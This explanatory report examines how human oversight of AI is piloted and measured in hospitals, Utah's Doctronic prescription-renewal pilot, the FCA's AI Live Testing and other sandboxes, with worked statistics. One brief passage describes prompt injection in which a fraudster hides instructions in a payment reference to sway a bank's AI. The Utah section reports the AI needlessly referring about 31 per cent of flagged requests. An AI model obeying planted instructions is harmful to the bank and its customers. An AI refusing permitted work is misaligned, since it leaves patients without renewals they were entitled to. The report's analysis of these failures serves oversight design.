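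The first stage would take at least 17 days and the second nearly six months, because doctors would then read only about 833 drafts a month. The chance of three or more serious errors in a monthly sample is about 5 per cent if the error rate stays at one in 1,000, and about 79 per cent if it rises to five in 1,000. Changes in the monitoring signals described in the previous section, or a single error that badly harms a patient, could also trigger a return to full review.

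The person who makes these decisions should preferably gain nothing from a reduction in review. The developer wants to sell a product that saves time, and the manager who pays the doctors wants to save money. A patient-safety lead could decide on each step down, while any senior doctor could restore full review at once. This only works if the hospital can find staff for full review, which would take more than 20 hours of reading a day. Doctors who have moved to other work may not be available.

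### Why a model update can reset the count

A run of clean cases is evidence only about the version of the AI that produced it, so replacing the underlying language model can reset the count. At an AI Airlock workshop on Eye2Gene, the tool for genetic eye diseases, regulators, clinicians and manufacturers disagreed about how to treat changes to a model. According to the MHRA's case study, some participants thought any retraining creates a new model, while others would call it an update if the architecture stayed the same and the system performed at least as well in validation. For the count of clean cases, how much the outputs have changed matters more than the label.

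The hospital may be able to avoid a complete restart by running stored cases through the new version. If an AI makes yes-or-no decisions and the new version reaches the same decision in 2,900 of 3,000 stored cases, reviewers need to examine only the other 100. The developer must not have tuned the new version on those cases, or it will look better than it is. A fresh period of full review is safer for an AI that interviews patients, since a new version may ask questions whose answers aren't in the stored conversations.

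None of this is possible unless the hospital knows about the update. Workshop participants wanted clinicians to have access to a continuous record of changes, with alerts for changes that could affect care. They also broadly agreed that developers could return to an earlier approved version if the plan specified the triggers and checks beforehand.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest test of using AI to replace some human reading comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether one radiologist would be enough for most women if AI helped identify those at higher risk. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading without AI.

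In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on higher-risk mammograms. Hernström and colleagues published the workload and cancer detection results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026.

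| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group, and screening found 29 per cent more cancers. The higher detection rate is not conclusive on its own, since some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, are more informative because some of them are cancers that the radiologists missed, and they are discovered whether or not anyone doubts the original reading.

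The interval-cancer rate was 12 per cent lower in the AI group, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The result met the trial's criterion for showing that AI-supported reading was no worse, but did not show that it reduced interval cancers. The trial needed more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up to reach even this degree of certainty.

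The trial tested one AI product with one make of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Less experienced radiologists might rely on the software more when it is wrong, as they did in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The software helped radiologists read the images and also determined how many radiologists would read them, so a product that only sorted cases might achieve less.

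The trial also had at least one radiologist read every woman's mammogram. Where only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, removing that reader would leave no human review, and MASAI provides no evidence on whether that is safe. A hospital copying the procedure with another product or other readers could start with double reading for everyone and compare the results before reducing it.

### Utah's prescription renewals

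A pilot in Utah is due to remove the doctor from most prescription renewals. Doctronic, a US health technology company, uses AI to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The software then checks the prescription against Surescripts, which holds pharmacies' dispensing records, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It either recommends a renewal or passes the request to a doctor.

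The legal basis is Senate Bill 149, a 2024 state law that allows state agencies to suspend enforcement of certain rules while a company tests an AI service, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The terms for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain licensing and telehealth rules against the company. It also waived some disciplinary rules for clinicians who act only as the named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient, but patients can still sue.

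The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. Either the state's AI office or Doctronic can end it at any time. Federal law still applies, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration, the federal regulator of medicines and medical devices, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

The signed agreement sets this schedule for review by physicians:

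| Phase | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of cases passed to doctors |

The signed schedule sets the first threshold at 250 patients in total and then requires a review of every decision for the next 1,000, though the state can amend it in writing. Press accounts describe the schedule differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. That would require at least 2,250 reviews, because the formulary, the list of medicines that the AI may renew, has at least nine classes. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10 per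 cent sample in the second phase instead of full review.

Even if reviewers found no serious errors among the 250 patients in the first phase, the true rate could be as high as 1.2 per cent by the rule of three. The list has about 190 medicines, so 250 patients would average little more than one per medicine. The agreement names several benchmarks, including the AI's approval rate and how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them and no limit on serious errors.

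The third phase could yield better statistics than the first two. If the service handled 100,000 renewals a year, physicians would review 5,000 to 10,000 of them. But they would review them after the prescription had gone to the pharmacy, and a patient might take an unsuitable medicine for weeks before anyone noticed.

The exclusions reduce the risk. The AI may not start new treatments or change doses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it also proposes requiring current laboratory results for patients taking three medicines on the signed list that affect blood clotting (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel), and a blood test for those taking a fourth, the diuretic chlorthalidone. The office also wanted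 to remove flecainide, a medicine for abnormal heart rhythms.

### What the first months showed

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and its physicians as carrying no more than minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

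In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases.

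That last figure is biased upwards because the second physician reviewed only cases the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. Second physicians apparently approved about two-thirds of the questioned renewals, so physicians clearly differed in how cautious they were. Some of the renewals the first physician approved might also have failed a second review. The State of Utah has said that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. A proper test of this claim would require second physicians to review a random sample of all recommendations without knowing what the first had decided.

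At 100,000 requests a year, the AI would recommend about 72,000 renewals. Even if the 97 per cent figure held, neither physician would be satisfied with the information the AI had gathered for about 2,160 of them. Most of these patients might come to no harm, but in the second and third phases their prescriptions would go to the pharmacy without a doctor's approval. The early figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent evaluation.

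The AI passed the remaining 28 per cent of requests to a physician. Physicians considered this appropriate in 69 per cent of those cases and overly cautious in 31 per cent, or about 87 of every 1,000 requests overall. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Such a change would be a good reason to restart the count, because the earlier results contain no AI approvals of requests like those in the overly cautious group. The state seems less eager to make the change. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's data sheet as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

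Doctors still had to approve every renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The pilot has therefore produced some evidence about the AI's recommendations but none about what happens when doctors stop checking them in advance.

### Objections from medical bodies

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It objected that the state had not consulted it beforehand, and warned that patients who keep renewing medicines without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied the next day that a physician was reviewing every renewal in the first phase. News From The States reported that the state declined to suspend the pilot but said it could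 change or cancel it if the system missed safety benchmarks. The state later set up a joint working group with the board.

The state's reply justifies continuing the first phase, but it doesn't answer the objection to later phases. The American College of Physicians asked the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe, effective and equitable. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that human review would become intermittent.

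Critics also wanted the AI to have access to patients' full medical records. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received, but a full record may also show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop the medicine. In its memorandum, the AI office responded that ordinary renewals often involve little information too. Pharmacists in Utah can issue some emergency refills without the prescriber's authorisation, and busy clinics approve many requests with limited review. Roughly a tenth to a quarter of US adults, depending on the survey, have no regular primary care provider, so strictly requiring a full record could exclude people the service might help most.

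The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and record why any of them refuse. Its comparison with ordinary care is reasonable, since a new service shouldn't have to meet a standard that existing ones routinely miss. But the office also acknowledged that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. It justified a softer requirement partly on the grounds that physicians review every renewal in phase 1. That reason will no longer apply when phase 1 ends, so the state should reconsider the requirement before then.

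Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget summarises, also found the contract unclear on Doctronic's liability for injuries. The company's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. The State of Utah has since reported changes to the terms, stronger requirements on medical records and the removal of one medicine from the list.

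Some newer pilots apply these lessons. In October 2026, Utah announced three more, including one by August AI for prescription renewals. The August AI pilot starts with lower-risk medicines and has clearer liability terms and outside evaluation, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. All three companies will need regulators' written consent before each later phase, according to the French article *L'Utah va devenir le premier État à autoriser l'IA*. This is better than a schedule based mainly on patient numbers, provided the regulators decide in advance what results they would accept.

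### The DeepX workshop

Medical device law raises the further question of whether a developer can get advance approval to reduce human review in stages. DeepX Health, a participant in the second phase of the AI Airlock, makes software that analyses close-up images of skin lesions and suggests a diagnosis or a referral. A clinician may confirm the result before anyone passes it on. The company wanted to know whether a predetermined change control plan, with set safeguards and evidence thresholds, could allow it to remove that confirmation gradually without full recertification at each step.

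DeepX explored reducing human review in stages at a workshop with regulators, manufacturers, clinicians and legal and policy specialists. Participants discussed slides, example performance data and draft plans. Nobody used a live system or measured what happened when clinicians stopped confirming results, so the workshop provides no evidence that reducing review would be safe.

Participants agreed that these plans should cover predefined, lower-risk changes with robust validation, but did not settle whether an increase in autonomy could qualify. In the case study the MHRA published, DeepX describes removing the clinician as a small workflow change that may have a large regulatory effect. The software and its stated purpose might stay the same, but the device could move into a higher risk class because nobody would check its output. The company found no established UK route for a proportionate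 review of such a change.

The same software might still perform differently with different patient groups. Participants in a related discussion noted that training data often come from patients whom clinicians have already selected for further assessment. In a pharmacy, the software would assess people whom nobody had selected, with a different mix of lesions and skin types. A thousand error-free cases from a dermatology clinic would therefore be weak evidence for removing the clinician's confirmation in a pharmacy, and a change control plan would need separate case counts for each setting.

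## Pilots in banks: supervised live testing and outside testers

AI Live Testing, the FCA's scheme for financial firms, could reveal more about oversight than the AI Airlock because participants use their AI with real customers. The FCA will publish its evaluation of the scheme in the first quarter of 2027, according to *FS25/5* (2025), a web page it has since updated. Until then, the available information is mostly about how the scheme works rather than what it has found.

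### How AI Live Testing works

Suppose a bank's monitoring software raises alerts about payments that could be money laundering. The bank has built an AI system that recommends closing or escalating each alert, and an investigator makes the decision. The bank wants to know whether investigators notice when the AI recommends closing a genuine case.

The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, which apply to the second group of firms, require a mature proof of concept, meaning a working prototype that the bank plans to put into use within the next few months. The bank must already have identified the AI's risks, done some testing, and worked out how to test the system live against clearly defined risks. Uses in support functions such as IT or human resources may be ineligible. A panel of FCA staff chooses among eligible applicants, looking for a mix of large and small firms, new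 kinds of use and potential benefits to consumers.

In the first phase, discovery, the bank explains what the AI is meant to achieve, how it is built, who oversees it and what would happen if it or a supplier failed. The bank and the FCA use this to agree on the main risks, which in this case might include investigators accepting the AI's recommendations too readily. They also agree on safeguards for the live period and on how the bank would deal with any harm.

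In the second phase, framework validation, the FCA examines the bank's plans for testing before and after launch, its guardrails and the data it will monitor. It judges the plans mainly by how well they address the risks identified in the discovery phase. If nobody mentioned careless review during discovery, a plan that doesn't measure it could pass.

In the third phase, the bank puts the AI into use, monitors it against the agreed risks and measures, and evaluates the findings with the FCA. Live testing lasts about six months for each group, depending on when there are enough data to judge the system. The FCA can suspend or end a firm's participation at any time, and a firm that materially changes its use of the AI has to discuss the change with the regulator.

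The FCA can also offer individual guidance, or waive or modify a requirement where appropriate. This goes further than the AI Airlock, whose candidates received advice but no exemptions.

Advai, the FCA's technical partner, supports the firms throughout. It receives all the information they give the FCA, and its staff work on FCA laptops under confidentiality agreements. Because Advai helps both the firms with their tests and the FCA with running the scheme, it is closer to a technical adviser than to an independent auditor. The terms exclude auditing and technical certification, so completing the scheme does not certify a bank's AI or its reviewers.

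The scheme covers human oversight, but its terms do not prescribe a way to measure it. The bank could plant known laundering cases among the AI's recommended closures and count how many of those cases investigators reopen. It could also just describe the investigators' role and record how often they agree with the AI. Either approach would give the FCA something to discuss about human oversight, but only the first would measure the investigators' catch rate.

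### The participating firms

The FCA announced seven firms for the first group (FCA, 2025) and eight for the second in 2026. Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, is in both.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (Scottish Widows), Palindrome, UBS |
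| Uses | Debt resolution, financial advice, customer engagement, complaints, help with spending and saving | Support for investment decisions, credit score insights, agentic payments, detection of money laundering, identity checks on customers |

The FCA lists the uses for each group without matching them to firms. These uses call for very different oversight. An investigator can read a money-laundering alert before the firm acts on it, and a complaints handler can edit a draft reply. In agentic payments, an AI agent makes payments on a customer's behalf, possibly without anyone checking each one. A result from one use would therefore be weak evidence about the others. With about 15 projects, the FCA may have only one or two of each kind.

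### Objections to the scheme

The FCA consulted on the scheme in 2025 and received 67 responses (*Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing*, 2025). Only 15 came from firms it regulates. The others included consultancies, technology companies and AI testing specialists, some of which could gain business from a testing scheme. Advai was among the respondents.

Most respondents welcomed the proposal, but they raised problems with oversight. They said there is no agreed framework for governing AI, including for the role of the human in the loop. They also said that risk committees understand privacy and security but are less clear about what makes an AI accurate enough, such as whether 90 per cent accuracy is sufficient or 95 is needed, and whether the AI should match the people who do the work now or clearly outperform them. One firm noted that people sometimes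 expect near-perfection from AI even when it already does better than a human reasonably could.

The bank should set its limit on the number of errors left after review, rather than on the AI's accuracy alone, because that number also depends on the share of errors that review catches.

Respondents also worried about what firms would risk by being candid. They wanted the FCA to keep live testing separate from its supervision of firms, and a few asked for a safe harbour, meaning some regulatory protection for firms that disclose their failures. Some said senior managers hesitate to approve AI because they may be held personally responsible and don't know which "reasonable steps" would protect them. These concerns also affect the evidence, because a bank that finds its investigators missing half the genuine cases has good reason to keep quiet if the same regulator could later act on the finding.

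The FCA agreed to consider the suggestions and went ahead with the scheme without answering each objection. Its *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) had excluded "corporate governance questions". The revised terms drop this exclusion and list governance and accountability, including the human in the loop, among the topics for discussion. This at least allows discussion of the framework that respondents had said was missing.

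The FCA changed its position less on candour. Its terms commit it to treating firms' information as confidential, but they don't provide a safe harbour or commit it to keeping the information from supervisors. The original proposal already included the possibility of guidance and waivers. The entry requirement also seems to have become easier to meet, since the proposal required "effective" testing before launch and the revised terms require "some".

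### What the FCA has published so far

The FCA originally planned to run the scheme for about 12 months and to publish interim findings where appropriate. It later extended testing to the end of 2026 and moved the evaluation report to 2027. The report will assess whether the scheme has met its stated objectives, which include helping firms deploy AI. Towers describes one aim as moving firms beyond "perpetual pilots". The scheme could do this without anyone measuring how well reviewers perform.

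On 19 October, the FCA published the report on good and poor practice it had promised for 2026, *AI in financial services* (2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the report draws on AI Live Testing, supervision, other work in the FCA's AI Lab and discussions with industry. The law firm counts 20 short case studies and notes that the examples create no new requirements.

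The findings on oversight are mainly about organisation. The FCA considers it good practice to define in advance when a person must step in and when staff must escalate a problem. National Law Review reports that the FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful rather than "a box-ticking exercise". Some firms had launched AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms also failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

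The FCA also warned firms against relying too much on a person to prevent bad outcomes, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), which covers the report and a speech by Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer. If people keep having to intervene, firms should consider changing the AI or how they use it. Compliance, risk and audit staff need enough expertise to challenge an AI system and the authority to intervene.

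This advice is sensible, and the cases of missing escalation routes are evidence that oversight can fail before any reviewer reads an output. But the law firms' summaries contain no catch rates and don't indicate which findings came from live testing and which from ordinary supervision. A bank that copies the good practices will have clearer responsibilities but will still have to find out whether its investigators catch errors.

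The scheme's popularity doesn't show whether firms' reviewers catch errors. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that applications to the FCA's AI Lab and Supercharged Sandbox, a service for firms at an earlier stage, rose by roughly 50 per cent in a year. Firms evidently find these services useful, perhaps because they get free expertise and early contact with the regulator, but they would have the same reasons to apply if their reviewers missed most errors.

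### Outside testers in Singapore

AI Live Testing gives all participants the same technical partner, whereas Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired each deployer with a specialist testing company. Pairing is attractive for a bank that bought its AI from a supplier because the tester has no product to defend and can find weaknesses that neither the bank nor the supplier thought to look for.

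One of the pilot's main findings was that testing needed human experts at every stage. In the money-laundering example, experts have to decide which mistakes matter before testing starts, because an outside tester may not know that wrongly closing an alert is far worse than needlessly escalating one. Experts are also needed to make the test cases realistic. An investigator will know that a flower shop's takings jump in mid-February, while an automated test-case generator may label the same deposits suspicious. Experts then have to grade the answers, or at least check whatever grades them.

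That last task is easy to underestimate, because testers increasingly use a language model as the judge. Suppose 5 per cent of the AI's case summaries contain an error, and the judge flags 80 per cent of the faulty summaries and 10 per cent of the good ones. It will report an error rate of 13.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1). If experts grade a sample and estimate that the judge flags a share *a* of faulty summaries and a share *b* of good ones, the bank can recover the true rate from the reported rate *r*:

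(*r* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Here the true rate is (0.135 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or 5 per cent. If the next version of the AI has a reported rate of 10.7 per cent, the formula gives a true rate of 1 per cent, a much larger improvement than the modest fall in the reported rate suggests. Without the experts' sample, the bank would badly misjudge both the number of errors and the size of the improvement.

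The need for experts in testing does not show that human review works in everyday use. A specialist who spends a day looking for faults has the time and the well-defined task that an investigator with 60 alerts to clear before the evening lacks. A bank that wants to learn about its oversight therefore has to include its own investigators in the test.

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, also covers AI agents and risks such as data leaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the AI will read. These additions matter to banks. For example, a fraudster could try to influence an AI by putting instructions in a payment reference, and an investigator who sees only the AI's summary might never see them.

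### Hong Kong's sandbox and automated checks

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which regulates the territory's banks, runs a sandbox for generative AI with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park. For the first group, announced in December 2024, it chose 15 uses from ten banks, working with four technology companies. A second group, announced in October 2025, has 27 uses from 20 banks and puts more weight on using AI to check other AI.

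Automated checks can help reviewers by marking doubtful passages, but they may also make people less careful with the rest. Suppose a bank's staff catch 60 per cent of errors in AI-drafted letters unaided. The bank then adds a checker that marks half of the errors, and staff catch 90 per cent of those. If they still catch 60 per cent of the unmarked errors, the overall catch rate rises to 75 per cent. If they start to trust unmarked text and catch only 30 per cent of the errors in it, the overall rate is 60 per cent, the same as without the checker.

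A bank that tests such a combination should therefore report the catch rates for marked and unmarked errors separately. It should also run one group of reviewers without the checker, because reviewers who use it may catch many marked errors but miss more of the unmarked ones than they would without it.

### Loan defaults arrive late

A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, whereas a doctor can compare an AI-drafted note with a recording on the same day. The outcome of a single loan also reveals little about the decision to make it. If a bank knowingly accepts a 5 per cent risk of default, about one such loan in 20 will default even though the loan officer did nothing wrong, so the bank can judge officers' decisions only across many loans.

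Suppose a bank compares two ways of reviewing an AI's lending recommendations, and that 4 per cent of loans will eventually default under one and 5 per cent under the other. It needs about 6,700 loans in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If only a quarter of the defaults occur in the first six months, a six-month live test would be comparing default rates of 1 per cent and 1.25 per cent, and would need about 28,000 loans in each group. A large bank could manage this, but a small lender probably couldn't.

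A bank can check only some of its officers' overrides against repayment data. It eventually learns how many applicants repaid if an officer approved them against the AI's recommendation, but nobody finds out whether applicants would have repaid if the officer rejected them when the AI would have approved them. The bank therefore sees the cost of lenient overrides but not of harsh ones, and officers who notice this may become stricter than they should be.

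The bank could lend to a small random share of the applicants whom officers wanted to reject, provided they pass the usual affordability checks. If it made 200 loans of £5,000, 15 per cent defaulted and it recovered half of each defaulted loan, it would lose about £75,000. That may be a reasonable price for the information, but some borrowers would end up with debts they can't repay, so the bank should keep the sample small and help those who fall behind.

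A bank can run the test more quickly on old applications, because it already knows how those loans turned out. Officers can review the applications with the AI's advice but without seeing the outcome. They have the same gap, though, because the bank has outcomes only for people who received loans. Respondents to the FCA's consultation also warned against relying too much on historical data, because market conditions change. The Joint Research Centre's experiment with lending professionals avoided the delay by having applicants complete a timed addition task beforehand, but performance on that task is a poor substitute for repayment.

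Early signs such as a missed first payment are a useful compromise. Before relying on them, the bank should check how well they predicted default in its past loans.

### Rare fraud and misleading catch rates

In fraud and money laundering detection, an overall catch rate can be misleading. Suppose 100 of a million payments are part of a laundering scheme. The bank's monitoring software raises 10,000 alerts, which include 80 of the 100. The AI makes a recommendation on each alert.

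| | Genuine cases | Harmless payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends escalating | 72 | 428 | 500 |
| AI recommends closing | 8 | 9,492 | 9,500 |
| All alerts | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

The AI makes 436 errors, of which 428 are needless escalations and 8 are wrong closures. Investigators who correct every needless escalation but miss every wrong closure, the type of error that lets a launderer through, still have a catch rate of 98 per cent. The bank should calculate a separate catch rate for each type of error and set its limit for wrong closures first.

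Measuring the second rate in ordinary work is slow, because the bank would need almost 174,000 alerts to collect 139 wrong closures, the number of errors the hospital needed for a precise estimate. Seeded errors are more practical here than almost anywhere else. Testers can take confirmed cases, change the names and amounts, and place them among the recommended closures. They should keep a record of the seeded cases outside the investigators' system, so that nobody reports an invented customer to the authorities.

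Confirmed cases are the ones that somebody detected, so they are probably easier to catch than those that escaped. Card fraud usually has a victim who complains, but money laundering often has none, and a bank that reports a suspicion may never hear whether it was right. Investigators could catch 90 per cent of copies of old cases but far fewer of a new kind. The bank could ask specialists to invent schemes it has not seen before, and it could report the results for those separately.

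The remaining 20 laundering payments never raised an alert, so no investigator will see them. A random sample of 5,000 of the 990,000 payments without an alert has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing any of them. Sampling payments that almost triggered an alert would be better, though this finds only schemes that resemble the ones the software already detects.

Respondents to the FCA's consultation raised a related concern about very unlikely but very harmful events, such as an AI misreading a market crisis. A six-month live test probably won't include one. A bank can rehearse such an event with invented data to check whether staff know how to intervene, but the rehearsal can't show how likely the event is.

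### Confidential data and closed models

Banks can rarely let outsiders check their results, because customer data are private and publishing which laundering schemes investigators miss would help launderers. Under the FCA's proposal, participants in AI Live Testing can't share competitively sensitive information with one another. The FCA will publish general lessons and seek approval before it releases anything confidential. Other banks may therefore learn that a check failed without learning how the firm measured the failure or what kind of error got through.

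The FCA could still ask firms to report a few standard figures, such as the number of seeded errors, the share that reviewers caught and the time reviewers had for each case. Combined across several firms, these figures would not reveal any customer's data or any bank's weakest point. Some respondents to the consultation asked for similar anonymised benchmarks, though for the performance of AI models.

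Confidentiality also hinders the banks. Respondents complained that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose how their models work, their known biases or their margins of error, so some firms used only models they had built themselves. A bank can still test a closed model by giving it cases with known answers. Updates during the test are a greater difficulty, as with the hospital's scribe, because large models can change without the user noticing, according to respondents. Mondaq reports that the FCA suggested firms obtain a contractual right to notice of updates, which would make live tests easier to interpret.

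### Payments faster than any reviewer

Some AI systems in finance act too quickly for people to check every action. Suppose a bank's payment agents make 50 payments a second, or 180,000 an hour. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each payment can check 120 an hour, so checking them all would take 1,500 reviewers working at once. If the bank holds back only the riskiest 0.1 per cent for review, two reviewers can check the resulting 180 payments an hour.

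For the other 99.9 per cent, a catch rate has little meaning because nobody reviews them in time. Oversight has to rely on limits on what the agent may do, automatic alarms and the ability to stop it. The bank can measure how much damage occurs before the stop takes effect. If one payment in 100 goes wrong and each error costs £50, the bank loses £25 a second. If the alarm takes 20 minutes to sound and the team takes another 10 to respond, the bank loses £45,000. Halving the team's response time would save £7,500, while halving the time to the alarm would save £15,000, so the bank should work on the alarm first.

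It can test both with a drill. Testers introduce a fault into a copy of the system that moves no real money and record when the alarm sounds, who responds and whether the agent stops. They should run some drills at night or when the usual manager is away, and check what happens to payments already in progress. They should also check that the person with the authority to stop the system can reach the screen needed to do it.

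Most banks may still have time to prepare. Legal 500 reports that 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full a Bank of England and FCA survey of financial firms, published in October 2026, had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The FCA also intends to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. Near misses are particularly informative about oversight because a bank that records whether a reviewer, an automatic limit or luck prevented the loss will learn which safeguards it can rely on as agents begin to act alone.

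## Pilots in public bodies: impact assessments and a withdrawn welfare system

A bank can learn from a near miss only once its AI is in use. Public bodies often try to find problems earlier by requiring officials to fill in an impact assessment. Suppose a benefits office wants an AI system to sort incoming letters by urgency. The official filling in the form has to say who would suffer if the system misread a letter, and realises that letters in poor English may end up at the bottom of the pile. The office can then change the system, have someone check the low-priority letters, or drop the idea.

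An impact assessment works as oversight only if the answers affect what the office does. An official could describe a risk accurately, write that staff will monitor it, and carry on as before.

### What a pilot of an assessment can measure

Testers can most easily measure completion, meaning how many officials finish the form and how long they take. They can also count newly found risks by comparing the finished forms with the office's earlier privacy and security checks. Few pilots seem to go far beyond these two measures, probably because a short survey can cover both.

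To measure agreement between assessors, two officials have to assess the same uses independently. When most uses are low-risk, the simple share of matching ratings is misleading. Suppose each official rates 90 of 100 uses as low-risk and 10 as higher-risk, and their ratings match for 84 uses. If they had assigned the same numbers of ratings at random, they would still have matched for about 82 (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is

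(*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is only 0.11, and the officials agree on just two of the higher-risk uses.

Changed decisions are even more informative. Testers can compare a project's plans before and after the assessment, and count the projects the office drops. They need a plan written before the assessment, because officials may credit the form with changes they would have made anyway.

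Prevented harm is the hardest outcome to measure. If 4 per cent of AI uses cause serious harm without an assessment and 2 per cent do with one, testers need about 1,140 uses in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An easier substitute is to give officials invented project descriptions with known risks and measure the share of risks they find with and without the form, which would be the assessment's equivalent of a catch rate.

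### The Australian pilot

Twenty-one agencies tested the draft form for Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) in late 2024. A taskforce with staff from 12 agencies had written it. According to the DTA's *Findings and recommendations*, the form has 11 sections. In the first three, an official describes the AI use and its expected benefits, rates the main risks and lists the measures planned against them. If every risk is low, the official can ask an executive to approve the use without completing the rest of the form. If any risk is medium or high, the official must complete the other eight sections, which include a legal review.

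This early exit keeps the paperwork short for low-risk uses, and most officials who used it finished within five working days. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* covers the 43 uses that agencies reported assessing. Officials stopped at section 3 for 22 uses and continued past it for 14, and agencies did not specify the type of assessment for the other seven. Only two uses were rated high-risk. Some officials continued with low-risk uses as an exercise.

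None of the 14 longer assessments reached the end of the form during the pilot, and none completed the legal review. Officials reported that their lawyers wanted to know exactly which legal aspects they were supposed to approve, and that legal advice usually takes at least several weeks. Some agencies would have had to hire outside lawyers. Comments on the legal review therefore came mostly from people who had read that step rather than used it.

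The DTA received 23 survey responses from 16 agencies. In its chart, 65 per cent of respondents reported that the form had helped to identify risks that existing processes would have missed, but its table of yes-or-no questions gives 68 per cent. Both figures fit 15 respondents, out of 23 in the chart and out of 22 in the table. The table's other percentages also fit a total of 22, although its heading gives 23. The counts below are calculated from the table's percentages.

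| Survey question | Yes | No | Not applicable or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the form help to identify risks that existing processes would have missed? | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| Did it help to manage risks that existing processes would not have managed? | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Did the assessment lead to changes in the project? | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| Did the official need specialist expertise? | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Did an approver ask for more information first? | 11 | 5 | 6 |

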